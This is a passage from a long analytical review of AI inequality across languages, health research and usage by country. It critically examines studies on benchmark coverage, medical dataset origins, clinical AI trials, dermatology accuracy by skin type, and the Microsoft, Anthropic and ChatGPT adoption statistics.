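Nobody can yet tell whether the gap is closing for most of the world's languages. Occhini and colleagues searched the ACL's collection of papers for benchmarks and found that, beyond about rank 196, a language was more likely than not to have none. Their search was deliberately strict, so it will have missed some benchmarks. Recent tests often include Swahili and Zulu, but both were already in class 2 in 2020, so good results for them are weak evidence about the 2,191 languages in class 0.

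### Multilingual systems and transfer between languages

The spillover hypothesis depends on transfer, in which training in one language improves a model's performance in another. Developers can train a model on unlabelled text in many languages and then give it labelled examples in only a few. If the model has learned to treat an English sentence and its Swahili translation alike, English messages labelled by whether they describe an emergency can also help it recognise emergencies in Swahili messages.

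Transfer works better between similar languages. Joshi and colleagues examined a database of grammatical features and the forms each can take, such as different word orders. Of 1,139 forms, 549 occurred in languages in classes 0 to 2 but in none of the better-resourced languages. A model trained on few examples of such a form may handle it badly. Joshi and colleagues suspected this was one reason for the high error rate in Amharic, which has nine of these forms, whereas its relative Arabic has none. But Amharic also had much less text and uses a different script, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of grammar.

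A model trained on many languages can still perform poorly in some of them. Roy and Roy cite a 2024 study of two large multilingual models, XGLM and BLOOM. In some low-resource languages, these models predicted text less well than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous word. Both models are now old, and the recent results in Kinyarwanda and Zulu suggest that transfer between languages has improved considerably since.

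Meta has made some of the most ambitious attempts to widen coverage. It released a translation system called No Language Left Behind in 2022 and turned to speech in 2025. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had never had speech recognition before. Joshi and colleagues had placed only 294 languages above class 0, so more than 1,300 of Meta's languages must have been in class 0 or missing from the list. The judgement that progress for class 0 was probably impossible now looks too pessimistic, at least for transcription.

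The system first learned general patterns of speech from recordings without transcripts. A second part, similar to a language model, then learned from transcribed recordings how to turn those patterns into text. For languages with little or no digital material, Meta worked with local organisations that recruited and paid native speakers. It has released a dataset covering more than 300 languages, with an average of 10 hours of transcribed speech per language.

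Speakers of other languages can add their own by providing a handful of recordings with transcripts, which the model uses as examples without further training. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that the results are less accurate than with full training, but the method reduces the fixed cost of adding a language to almost nothing. The models are free to download, and the smallest can run on low-power devices. That could help in places such as rural Bangladesh, where only 36.5% of people use the internet, according to Roy and Roy.

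Omnilingual ASR supports both hypotheses. One model can serve hundreds of populations, and data from some languages helps it with others, as the spillover hypothesis predicts. But general progress in speech recognition had not reached those 500 languages by itself, so Meta had to make them a goal and pay for new recordings. Keren and colleagues explain that researchers usually avoid such languages because collecting data is expensive and the work does little to raise scores on popular benchmarks. Some researchers also worry about taking a community's language data without giving anything back.

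To be useful, a health assistant that can transcribe a question in a small language also needs a model that can interpret the question and answer it correctly. Occhini and colleagues warn of "representation washing", in which long lists of supported languages hide poor performance in areas such as health care and education.

Evidence of benefit is often missing from smaller projects as well. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026) read the abstracts and introductions of 100 papers on multilingual technology and low-resource languages. Serving a community was a stated goal in about 55% of the papers, and reducing inequality in 48%. Ousidhoum and colleagues found weak support for the claims in 42% of the papers, such as anecdotes, self-citation or a vague link between the technology and its supposed benefits. They didn't rule out better evidence later in some of the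 papers. A new dataset can be valuable for research without helping speakers, and its existence doesn't show that they wanted it.

### Why some languages get more attention

The supply of text is one explanation for why some languages have more models than others. In one of Occhini and colleagues' analyses, the strongest predictor of the number of models was whether a language had a translation of the Bible, which gives developers sentences they can align with the same sentences in other languages. A Bible translation could also indicate only that a language has an established writing system. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because Occhini and colleagues identified 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that had fewer than three models despite having good foundations for developing them. For some of these languages, the foundations were grammars and archives, which labs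 may find harder to use than large amounts of web text.

Markets explain some of the remaining differences. GDP predicts the number of papers about a language better than the number of speakers does, and Occhini and colleagues found that income, education and internet access predicted the number of models after they accounted for text and other AI resources. But markets can't explain the attention to Latin or North Sami, or why Microsoft offered translation into Klingon, an invented language from *Star Trek*, in 2013, when Igbo and Somali had no translation system.

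Government support sometimes makes up for a language's small market. Occhini and colleagues attribute the large number of models for the Saami languages to the European Union's support for minority languages. Security concerns can also motivate government support. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States paid for large projects on Arabic and its dialects, and Lupaşcu and colleagues argue that the resulting tools still support research. A government's support for AI doesn't necessarily extend to every language in the country. China's investment in AI has benefited Mandarin but has done little for Tibetan and Uyghur.

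The case of Ukrainian is the closest parallel in language research to the baby boom experiment in drug research. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 suddenly increased foreign interest in the language for reasons unrelated to its supply of text or the wealth of its speakers. A research centre for Ukrainian language technology opened in 2023, and researchers produced many datasets for detecting propaganda and disinformation. This suggests that political interest can redirect research within a few years. But language models were also spreading rapidly, and it is hard to tell how much of the new research the war caused without comparing Ukrainian with similar languages. Much of this work also concerned information warfare, so more research on a language doesn't always mean more research on its speakers' everyday needs.

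Local researchers probably account for some of the attention to Amharic. Two Ethiopian universities, Addis Ababa and Bahir Dar, appear on 27 and 22 of the African papers, and research on Amharic had begun by 2005. The number of papers on African languages also rose sharply after 2019, as volunteer communities such as Masakhane brought native speakers into the research. Blasi and colleagues found a similar effect in grammatical analysis, where volunteer experts extended coverage to many languages at low cost. They doubted that volunteer work would be enough for translation or speech synthesis, which need more data and computing power.

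Local researchers often depend on outside money. The funders named most often in the African papers were the US National Science Foundation (52 papers), Google (47) and South Africa's National Research Foundation (42). Large collaborations don't always lead to lasting careers. Ousidhoum and colleagues found that many people who joined papers with at least 15 authors did not appear to publish in the field again.

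## Audits of health data and health research

Gaps in health data may be harder to get around than gaps in language data, because people who speak a neglected language can sometimes use a second one, while patients can't change their disease or skin colour. Researchers have looked for such gaps in funding, datasets and clinical trials, and among the patients whom clinicians treat with the help of AI.

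Most of the tools in these audits do a single job, such as finding tumours on scans, and come from universities, hospitals and makers of medical devices. The audits are therefore better evidence about medical research than about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose general-purpose models learn much of their medical knowledge from text.

### Public funding and the burden of disease

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of medical research in the United States. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used language models to classify the descriptions of 58,746 projects from 2025. About one in six (9,363) made substantial use of AI. These projects received $675,129 on average, compared with $595,135 for the others. In total, the AI projects received about $6.3 billion, including money for work that didn't involve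 AI.

Nananukul and Kejriwal report that the three largest fields, cancer, ageing and mental health, received 50.1% of the funding for AI projects. Research on health disparities, which includes the health of minorities and rural Americans, accounted for 5.7% of projects (536 of 9,363). They present the 5.7% as a share of funding, but the error makes little difference because the three largest fields had a similar share of projects, 51%.

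It is harder to judge whether 5.7% is low, because Nananukul and Kejriwal don't give the share for projects without AI. The NIH may neglect disparities just as much in the rest of its work. The projects were also difficult to classify. The first attempt left 41.5% of AI projects without a named disease area, and the revised one left 17.7%. A project on breast cancer among rural women could have been counted under cancer instead of disparities. The disparities category also concerns Americans, so even a much larger share would not necessarily help patients in Malawi.

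Comparing research with the burden of disease gives a clearer standard. Health economists usually measure burden in disability-adjusted life years, which add up the years that people lose to illness, disability and early death. *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) matched 8.6 million medical papers from 1999 to 2021, most of them unrelated to AI, to the burden of the diseases they dealt with. Relative to their burden, cancer was overrepresented in the papers, while heart disease, respiratory infections, and conditions of mothers and newborns were underrepresented. In 2019, respiratory infections and tuberculosis caused about 8% of the burden but were the subject of 3% of the papers.

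Cancer's large share of AI funding continues an older pattern. Schmallenbach and colleagues found that the mismatch between research and disease burden halved between 1999 and 2019 because infectious diseases declined, while researchers hardly changed what they studied. Papers with industry involvement matched the burden about as well as other papers, except for late-stage drug trials, which matched it less well. That exception fits the economic theory, because companies think most about paying customers when a product is close to sale.

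Research can shift quickly when a disease alarms rich countries. Because of COVID-19, the share of papers on respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% in 2019 to 12–14% in 2020 and 2021.

Health research is spread more unevenly across countries than across diseases. High-income countries have 16% of the world's people and 10% of its disease burden but produce close to 80% of its health research, while low-income countries produce 0.6%, according to *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (2020).

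*On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (2026) criticises the idea that research should be proportional to disease burden. One of its examples is a study that called the World Health Organization's budget for 1994–2007 skewed because 87% of it went to infectious diseases that caused less than 15% of the global burden. But if rich countries were neglecting those diseases, the organisation may have been right to concentrate on them. A disease can also cause a large burden because people can't get a cheap existing treatment, in which case new clinics may be more useful than new research. A mismatch between funding and burden is therefore a reason to look for neglect, but it doesn't prove neglect.

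### Where the data come from

Later papers most often quote a figure from *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022). The team searched for clinical AI papers published in 2019 and used a language model to pick out 7,314 that qualified. The United States supplied 40.8% of the datasets in these papers and China 13.7%.

These percentages come from two random samples of 300 papers each, out of 7,314. Reviewers looked up the origin of the data by hand and found it for 505 papers. The US share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other. That gap is too wide to be due to chance, so the reviewers may have applied different rules. One sample includes four datasets listed as North Korean that more likely came from South Korea. The US would still lead if such errors were corrected, but "around 40%" is more precise than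 the study can support. The two samples together included two datasets from Africa (Zambia and South Africa) and seven from South Asia.

A more recent audit, *State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026), examined 45 public collections of abdominal CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-rays. About 75% came from North America and Europe, and none came from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

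Developers often build a new dataset by adding labels to an old one, so only 23,746 of the 47,049 scans in the collections are original. LiTS, a set of liver scans from seven centres in Europe, Canada and Israel, supplied all the scans for one later dataset and 94% of those for another. Early choices about whose scans to include therefore carry over into later datasets, and a collection can grow much larger without including any new kind of patient.

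Danaei and colleagues also rated the 22 datasets with at least 100 public scans for several kinds of bias, and judged 16 to be at high risk of racial bias. That rating applies to any dataset with a single racial group, not just to those with mostly white patients, and five of the 16 are Chinese. The audit leaves out private hospital data, which companies may use for their products, and public datasets that no peer-reviewed paper has used.

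Eye images have attracted more commercial interest. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 36 AI products for analysing these images that regulators had approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Thirteen only detected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Seven products had no published evidence. The evidence for the other 29 covered 192 datasets or groups of patients, and reported ethnicity for only 21% of them.

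A buyer in Kenya therefore often could not find out whether a product had been tested on people like her patients. But the choice of disease may suit poorer countries well, since diabetes is common there too and eye specialists are scarce. Two of the products come from Indian companies, and one of those two works with a handheld camera, which is easier to take to a village than a tabletop machine.

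The widest gap is in genetics. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) analysed the main catalogue of studies that search the genome for variants linked to disease. People of European ancestry made up 87.0% of participants but about 9% of the world's population. People in the catalogue's category for South Asian and other Asian ancestry made up 0.4% of participants but 33.8% of the population. The totals count many people more than once because many studies reuse data from the same large research collections. This probably increases the European share, but it also reflects how much more often scientists use European data.

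### Clinical trials

Trials show where AI has been tried on patients or their records, not just what data developers could have used. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) identified 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry, up to April 2026. Western Europe had 33% of them, North America 27%, East Asia 21%, Africa 2.2% and South Asia 1.0%.

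A population's coverage gap is the difference between its share of people, or of need, and its share of data or studies. The table compares three kinds of research with the population figures that Wang, Boyd and colleagues use. The row for clinical AI datasets comes from the 505 papers that Celi and colleagues labelled by hand.

| | Africa | South Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's people | 18.6% | 24.2% |
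| Share of datasets in clinical AI papers, 2019 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Share of studies using electronic health records, 2024 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of registered AI trials, to April 2026 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

For trials, the coverage gap is 16.4 percentage points for Africa and 23.2 for South Asia. The sources may draw the regions slightly differently, but the gaps are far too large for that to matter. A bigger problem is that the registry is American and probably undercounts trials from India, China and Africa, where researchers can use national or regional registries instead. But even if it missed half of South Asia's trials, the region's true share would still be only about 2%.

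Many of these "trials" also don't test anything on patients. Rokach classifies 3,259 as checking a model against old records and another 1,802 as running it silently in a hospital, without influencing care. The median study has 193 participants. A country that hosts more of these studies gains experience and perhaps some trained staff, but its patients may not receive better treatment.

Infectious diseases account for only 1.5% of the trials but 10.9% of the AI projects in the NIH's portfolio, so the low share of trials isn't simply due to a lack of public money. Part of the difference may come from the labels. The largest specialty in Rokach's count is ear, nose and throat medicine, with 1,994 trials, compared with 1,295 for cancer. He attributes this to the many systems that analyse endoscope images, but the result is surprising enough to cast some doubt on the counts for other specialties.

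### Patients and the Gini coefficient

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, tried to find out who benefits from AI that has reached clinical practice. With the help of software, they searched 296,499 papers and selected 510 on systems that regulators had approved or clinicians were using. They dropped 339 that lacked details of the patients or the system's performance. The remaining 171 studies included 209,772 patients.

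Among the studies that gave a location, 62.2% of the patient groups came from high-income countries and 32.9% from upper-middle-income ones, including China. Only 4.9% came from lower-middle-income countries, and none from low-income countries. The Gini coefficient for the distribution was 0.97.

As with the models for different languages, the coefficient is the average difference in the number of studies between two randomly picked countries, divided by twice the average number per country. The same country can be picked twice. In the following invented example, four countries share eight studies, an average of two each.

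| Studies in each country | Average difference between two picks | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 |
| 5, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

With four countries, the coefficient can't exceed 0.75, and this maximum gets closer to 1 as the number of countries grows. Adding countries that have no studies also raises the coefficient. If four such countries were added to the second row, its coefficient would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, although nothing would have changed for the original four.

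This matters for the figure of 0.97, because most of the world's countries and territories are small. Chen and colleagues found patient groups in 33 countries, and their maps cover 251 countries and areas. If the calculation included all 251, the coefficient would have been 0.87 even with studies divided equally among the 33. A fair distribution wouldn't score zero either, since India ought to have many more studies than Malta. The coefficient also gives a study of 50 patients the same weight as a study of 50,000. The shares by income are easier to interpret and are striking on their own.

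*Disparities in clinical studies of AI enabled applications from a global perspective* (Yang, Nair and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 159 studies in which AI had influenced patients' care. High-income countries hosted 74.0% of them, and only one took place in a low-income country, Mozambique. By these counts, high-income countries host between three fifths and three quarters of the clinical studies of AI but have 10% of the disease burden. This distribution is very unequal, but apparently no more so than that of medical research as a whole.

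Both searches ended in January 2024, and both count published studies rather than actual use. They leave out a hospital that buys an AI system but never writes a paper about it, and a nurse who asks ChatGPT about a patient. Most people who get medical help from AI today probably use general models, and these audits miss nearly all of them.

### Studies that use data from poorer countries

The pattern is different for newborn deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* (Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2018 to 2024 that tried to predict deaths around birth or related risks such as premature birth.

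| Region | Studies by authors' location | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 18 | 6 |
| North America | 14 | 6 |
| Asia | 12 | 21 |
| Africa | 1 | 7 |
| South and Central America | 1 | 6 |

Europeans and North Americans wrote most of the studies, but most of the data came from elsewhere. India and Brazil supplied five datasets each, more than any other country. The review later mistakenly states that 69.6% of the studies used European or North American data, but that figure is the share of studies written by Europeans and North Americans. Anyone who judged the field by its authors would wrongly conclude that it ignored poorer countries.

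The coverage gap remains. Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia have over 80% of newborn deaths, but all of Africa supplied 15% of the datasets. That is still several times Africa's share of AI trials. Researchers seem to work where the deaths occur when studying problems that rich countries have largely solved.

The families may not benefit, because a team in London can publish a model based on Bangladeshi births without any clinic in Bangladesh ever using it. Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz found that most of the work consists of isolated prediction models, and that few studies test a model on a different population. One promising exception is a model based on routine surveillance data that health workers in India, Nepal and Bangladesh already collect.

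India has also started to build its own datasets. The Medical Imaging Datasets for India (MIDAS) programme is a partnership between the country's medical research council, the Indian Institute of Science and a technology park. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (Rana, Bhagat and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme grades each dataset from bronze to diamond, based on how well it represents patients and on its documentation, technical quality and governance. The first dataset to earn a gold grade contains 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six Indian cancer centres. It came out in October 2024, and users downloaded it 738 times within a month of the programme adding it to India's national AI repository.

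A thousand images is a small collection, and downloads don't show that anyone has built a better tool. Some of the paper's authors work for the medical research council, so they have an interest in presenting the programme as a success. But mouth cancer is unusually common in India, and a dataset from American hospitals would be a poor substitute. The licence forbids commercial use, which keeps foreign companies from profiting freely from Indian patients' images but also stops Indian start-ups from using them in products without separate permission.

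### Accuracy for patients missing from the data

A gap in the data harms patients only if the resulting tools work worse for them or if nobody builds the tools. The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from skin disease. Doctors often classify skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. A model trained on images of inflammation mainly on light skin may learn to rely on redness, which is much less visible on dark skin.

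*Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reviews several tests. In one, by Kamulegeya and colleagues, an app called Skin Image Search got 17% of diagnoses right on type VI skin, compared with 69.9% on lighter skin. The second figure comes from the app's training results, which weakens the comparison because apps usually do worse outside their training conditions, whatever the patient's skin colour. Accuracy on type VI skin also varied greatly by disease. It was about 80% for dermatitis and zero for fungal infections, so a different mix of patients would have produced a very different average.

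Patel Housley and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by giving ChatGPT-4o images of several skin types in the same test. Its accuracy on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, was 71% for the lightest skin (types I and II) and 42% for the darkest (types V and VI), and the ranges of uncertainty (62–78% and 30–54%) don't overlap. The model recognised 100% of actual melanomas on the lightest skin and 43% on the darkest, but the ranges given for these two figures suggest they mean only five out of five and three out of seven. The test is good evidence that the model was less accurate on dark skin, but it apparently included too few melanomas to give a good estimate of how many the model would miss. ChatGPT-4o is also now an old model.

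Neither test proves that missing data caused the difference. Some diseases might be harder to see on dark skin, for doctors as well as software. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* addressed this by training one model on images of lighter skin and another on an equal number of images of darker skin. The model for lighter skin still did better, which suggests that equal numbers may not be enough. But the experiment had to be made smaller because there were too few images of darker skin.

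A result in the opposite direction supports the view that training data causes the gap in accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that a model trained mainly on East Asian skin did badly on white American patients. White skin isn't generally harder to diagnose, so the mismatch with the training images is the more likely cause. The review also reports that only 2.1% of the images in one assessment were labeled with skin type, so most developers can't check for the problem.

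For medicine more broadly, Chen and colleagues compared AI systems with clinicians who had judged the same cases:

| Patients | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as the system's development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% |
| Black and multiracial patients | 79.7% | 79.2% |

The AI systems clearly outperformed clinicians when tested where they were developed. They did not when tested elsewhere, though the clinicians' 2.2-point lead there could easily be chance. These averages come from different systems, so the drop from 82.9% to 74.1% doesn't show how much worse any single system performs in a new setting. "Elsewhere" can also mean a hospital in the next city, with different scanners but similar patients.

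The last two rows are too uncertain to support Chen and colleagues' reading that AI can match clinicians even for groups missing from the data. At most eight of the patient groups came from lower-middle-income countries, and with so few, even a real difference of five points would be hard to detect. When a study did not report patients' race, Chen and colleagues also inferred it from the patients' country, which would count most Black patients in Britain as white.

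Even a system that only performs as well as clinicians could be valuable where patients rarely see one, as long as a wrong answer doesn't keep them from travelling to a specialist when they need one.

Tuberculosis screening shows that AI can work well in poor countries. Since 2021, World Health Organization recommendations have allowed software to read chest X-rays in place of a person in screening people aged 15 or over for the disease. The software gives each X-ray a score, and people above a chosen threshold have a laboratory test to confirm or rule out the disease. A false alarm therefore leads to an unnecessary test and some worry, but seldom to the wrong treatment. Health programmes can adjust the threshold to suit their patients and supply of tests.

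This success provides little evidence about whether a tool can work without local data, because developers built the software for countries where tuberculosis is common and radiologists are scarce. The Indian company Qure.ai makes one of the best-known products, qXR. Screening programmes run by governments and donors gave such companies a market, even though most patients could not have paid. This is a case of steering that favoured poorer populations, much like the new road-repair system in Tanzania.

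### What developers choose and what limits them

Missing and incomplete records limit the data that developers can train on. Wang, Boyd and colleagues attribute the scarcity of studies from Africa and South Asia partly to hospitals adopting electronic records late or not at all, and partly to weak research infrastructure and too little money to digitise records. Where records exist, they are often incomplete. In the studies of newborn deaths, 20–35% of the values for some important measurements were commonly missing, especially in poorer places. Replacing missing values with estimates doesn't fully solve the problem, because the patients with missing values tend to differ from the rest.

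Laws also restrict the use of good records. Privacy rules in the United States and the European Union limit what hospitals can share, and can require them to remove details that a model would need. Many poorer countries, by contrast, lack clear rules on who may use the data, so institutions don't share them, as Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz point out. India passed a data protection law in 2023, but Rana and colleagues note that few such laws explain how researchers may send patient data across borders.

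Limits on health data help explain why medical AI concentrates on certain specialties. Radiology, where hospitals store scans in standard digital formats, made up 40.4% of the papers whose specialty Celi and colleagues labelled. Rokach writes that AI follows "the path of least data resistance", and Hao and colleagues found the same tendency across the natural sciences. In medicine, this tendency favours rich patients because their hospitals keep better records.

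Companies also have less control over the research agenda in medicine than in language models. Academic or non-profit institutions sponsor 83% of the registered AI trials. The shortage of trials in Africa therefore reflects the priorities of universities, hospitals and their funders much more than those of technology companies, which have done little medical research.

Developers do choose which disease to work on, whether their software needs an expensive camera, where to test it and whether to publish the results by ethnicity. Testing on an existing dataset from another country costs far less than collecting a new one. Reporting patients' age, sex and ethnicity costs almost nothing if the hospital has recorded them, yet according to Rana and colleagues, only 3.6% of the US regulatory filings for AI devices disclosed race or ethnicity. Privacy law can't explain much of that, because a summary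 table doesn't identify individual patients.

Buyers and regulators can change these choices. Rana and colleagues describe an award from England's National Health Service whose final payment depends on the software meeting targets for accuracy and fairness on a national set of chest images. This gives companies a reason to check how their software performs for every group in the test. A health ministry in a poorer country could set the same condition, but it would first need its own test images and a budget large enough to interest companies.

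## Usage records and user surveys

Papers, benchmarks and datasets record what researchers worked on, while usage records show who used the results and for what. Most usage records belong to the companies that sell the models, and each company sees mainly its own customers.

### Language and the number of users

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fewer people use AI in countries whose main language has little text online. The researchers work at Microsoft and used its estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies.

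The researchers first sorted languages into three groups, using a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. English, Spanish and Mandarin are high-resource languages, Hindi, Bengali and Arabic are in the middle, and Chichewa is low-resource. The researchers then used GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language from the CIA World Factbook, and gave the country that language's label.

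In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in low-resource-language countries used AI, compared with 21.3% in other countries. Because low-resource-language countries are also poorer, Misra and colleagues adjusted for GDP per capita, access to electricity, internet access and the age of the population. Their method gives more weight to comparison countries that resemble the low-resource group on these measures, so a poor French-speaking country counts for far more than Switzerland.

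After the adjustment, an estimated 12.1% of people in the low-resource group would use AI if language were no obstacle, while 10.0% actually did. Closing this 2.1-point gap would increase the number of users by about 21% (95% confidence interval: 4% to 38%). The paper's headline figure of 20% comes from this increase, but as a share of the expected 12.1%, the shortfall is 17%. The gap is less than a fifth of the unadjusted difference, so income, infrastructure and age seem to matter much more than language.

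The estimate is fragile. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective size of only about 21 countries. Misra and colleagues tried four methods, which gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, and two of the four confidence intervals just included zero. Some of the country labels are also debatable. Nigeria, Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, although many of their people speak local languages with little text. Indonesia counts as low-resource, although the paper lists Indonesian in the middle group. Misra and colleagues say other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps.

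Several confounders remain because the adjustment leaves out literacy, education, subscription prices and the share of people with office jobs. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* identifies weak management and institutions as further obstacles. If low-resource-language countries do worse on any of these, the study attributes some of the effect to language. The study also did not measure how well models work in each language, so it can't confirm that bad answers put people off.

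All the usage data come from Microsoft. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that analysts start with activity recorded by Microsoft's own systems, then adjust for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. The figures are probably least reliable where most people go online on phones that run another company's software.

### Whether poorer countries are catching up

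Microsoft divides the world into a "North" of mostly rich countries and a "South" of mostly low- and middle-income ones. The first three rows of the table come from Microsoft's report. The last row comes from *微软报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that covered the next edition of the report.

| Period | Users in the North | Users in the South | Gap (percentage points) | South as a share of North |
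|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

As Microsoft says, the gap between the North's and the South's rates of use is widening in percentage points. The ratio between them has stayed roughly the same, with the South's rate a little over half the North's throughout. At its latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, the South would need about two more years to reach the level the North had in the first half of 2025.

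Anthropic's records show a wider gap. The company scores each country by dividing its share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Singapore scored 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On average, a working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%, and that low-adoption countries had fallen slightly further behind. Over the same period, differences between US states shrank.

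Income explains part of the difference in use between countries. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher GDP per capita used Claude 0.7% more, which implies about 60% more use in a country twice as rich. However, Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, found in Anthropic's own data that this relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Income helps predict that Singapore will use Claude more than Nigeria, but it is little help in predicting which middle-income countries will use it most. Language, skills, government policy and the product itself may also explain some of the differences.

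OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* sounds more hopeful. It reports that ChatGPT is growing fastest in low- and middle-income countries, according to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026). The gap between these countries and richer ones can still widen. If the share of people using ChatGPT rises from 2% to 4% in one country and from 30% to 36% in another, use has doubled in the first, but the gap has grown from 28 to 32 percentage points. ChatGPT may also have spread more widely than Claude, which is especially popular with programmers.

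The fastest growth in Microsoft's data is in Asia, which the company attributes partly to better performance in local languages. On one set of exam questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, while the later GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. The share of people in Japan who use AI rose by 34% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, although new national policies also took effect there. Five of the 15 fastest-growing economies (Mongolia, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Cambodia) had been labelled low-resource by Misra and colleagues, so a small language evidently doesn't prevent rapid growth, at least from a low starting point.

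### What people use chatbots for

People in poorer countries also used early chatbots for different purposes. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) draws on a sample of 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The sample includes at most 250 users from each country and excludes anyone with fewer than five conversations.

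A language model then sorted the conversations into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure. It agreed with one of the two human reviewers on 73.8% of a test set, slightly more often than the reviewers agreed with each other.

In two thirds of countries, schooling was the main purpose for most users. The researchers compared use for each purpose with GDP per capita using a rank correlation, which is 1 if countries rank in the same order on both measures and −1 if the order is reversed. It was −0.64 for schooling, −0.38 for paid work and 0.69 for leisure. People in poorer countries tended to use the chatbot relatively more for study and work, and those in richer countries more for leisure. By contrast, studies of the early internet had found that disadvantaged people spent more of their time online on entertainment.

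Daepp and Slaughter suggest three explanations. Students may be the first to try AI in every country, and poorer countries were at an earlier stage of adoption. People in rich countries may have done their paid work on better subscription chatbots, so that work would not appear in Bing's records. Or people in poorer countries may need more help with studying. Only the third explanation would mean that the pattern will last.

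The same records suggest that people switched to English when a chatbot handled their own language badly. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of the population that speaks it, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally lower. Most languages in which models answered fewer than about 65% of test questions correctly were used less than a hundredth as much as English. The average score for five African languages was 41.3%.

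Early users might have chosen English even if the chatbot had been excellent in Hausa. They were often students, who are more likely than their neighbours to know English and may have lessons in it. The data also date from 2024, and performance in many languages has improved since.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have more recent data that don't come from a company. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations up to February 2026. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work.

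Schooling is much less dominant here than in the Bing records, but the studies differ in several ways. "Personal" is a broad category that covers leisure, health and household matters, and ChatGPT's users may have changed as it spread. Anthropic saw a similar shift among Claude users worldwide between November 2025 and February 2026, when coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. It attributes this partly to school holidays and partly to an influx of casual users.

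Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found local uses that OpenAI's standard categories do not show. Health and wellness stood out in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, current affairs in Nigeria, and religious questions in both Nigeria and Pakistan. The category "Practical Guidance", for instance, does not separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. Public benchmarks for AI agents concentrate on programming, so much of this use appears to be a by-product of the models' general ability, although labs may have trained for some of it privately.

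The participants were not typical of people in their countries. The researchers recruited them through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Two thirds were men, and the median age in Pakistan was 24. The study also leaves out people who use AI through WhatsApp or a search engine, which may be how people with cheap phones usually use it.

### The value of the time saved

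Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tried to put a price on this use. They started with Anthropic's records, which match a sample of Claude conversations to tasks in the O*NET database of occupations. For each task in each country, they calculated

value = number of conversations × hours saved per conversation × local hourly wage.

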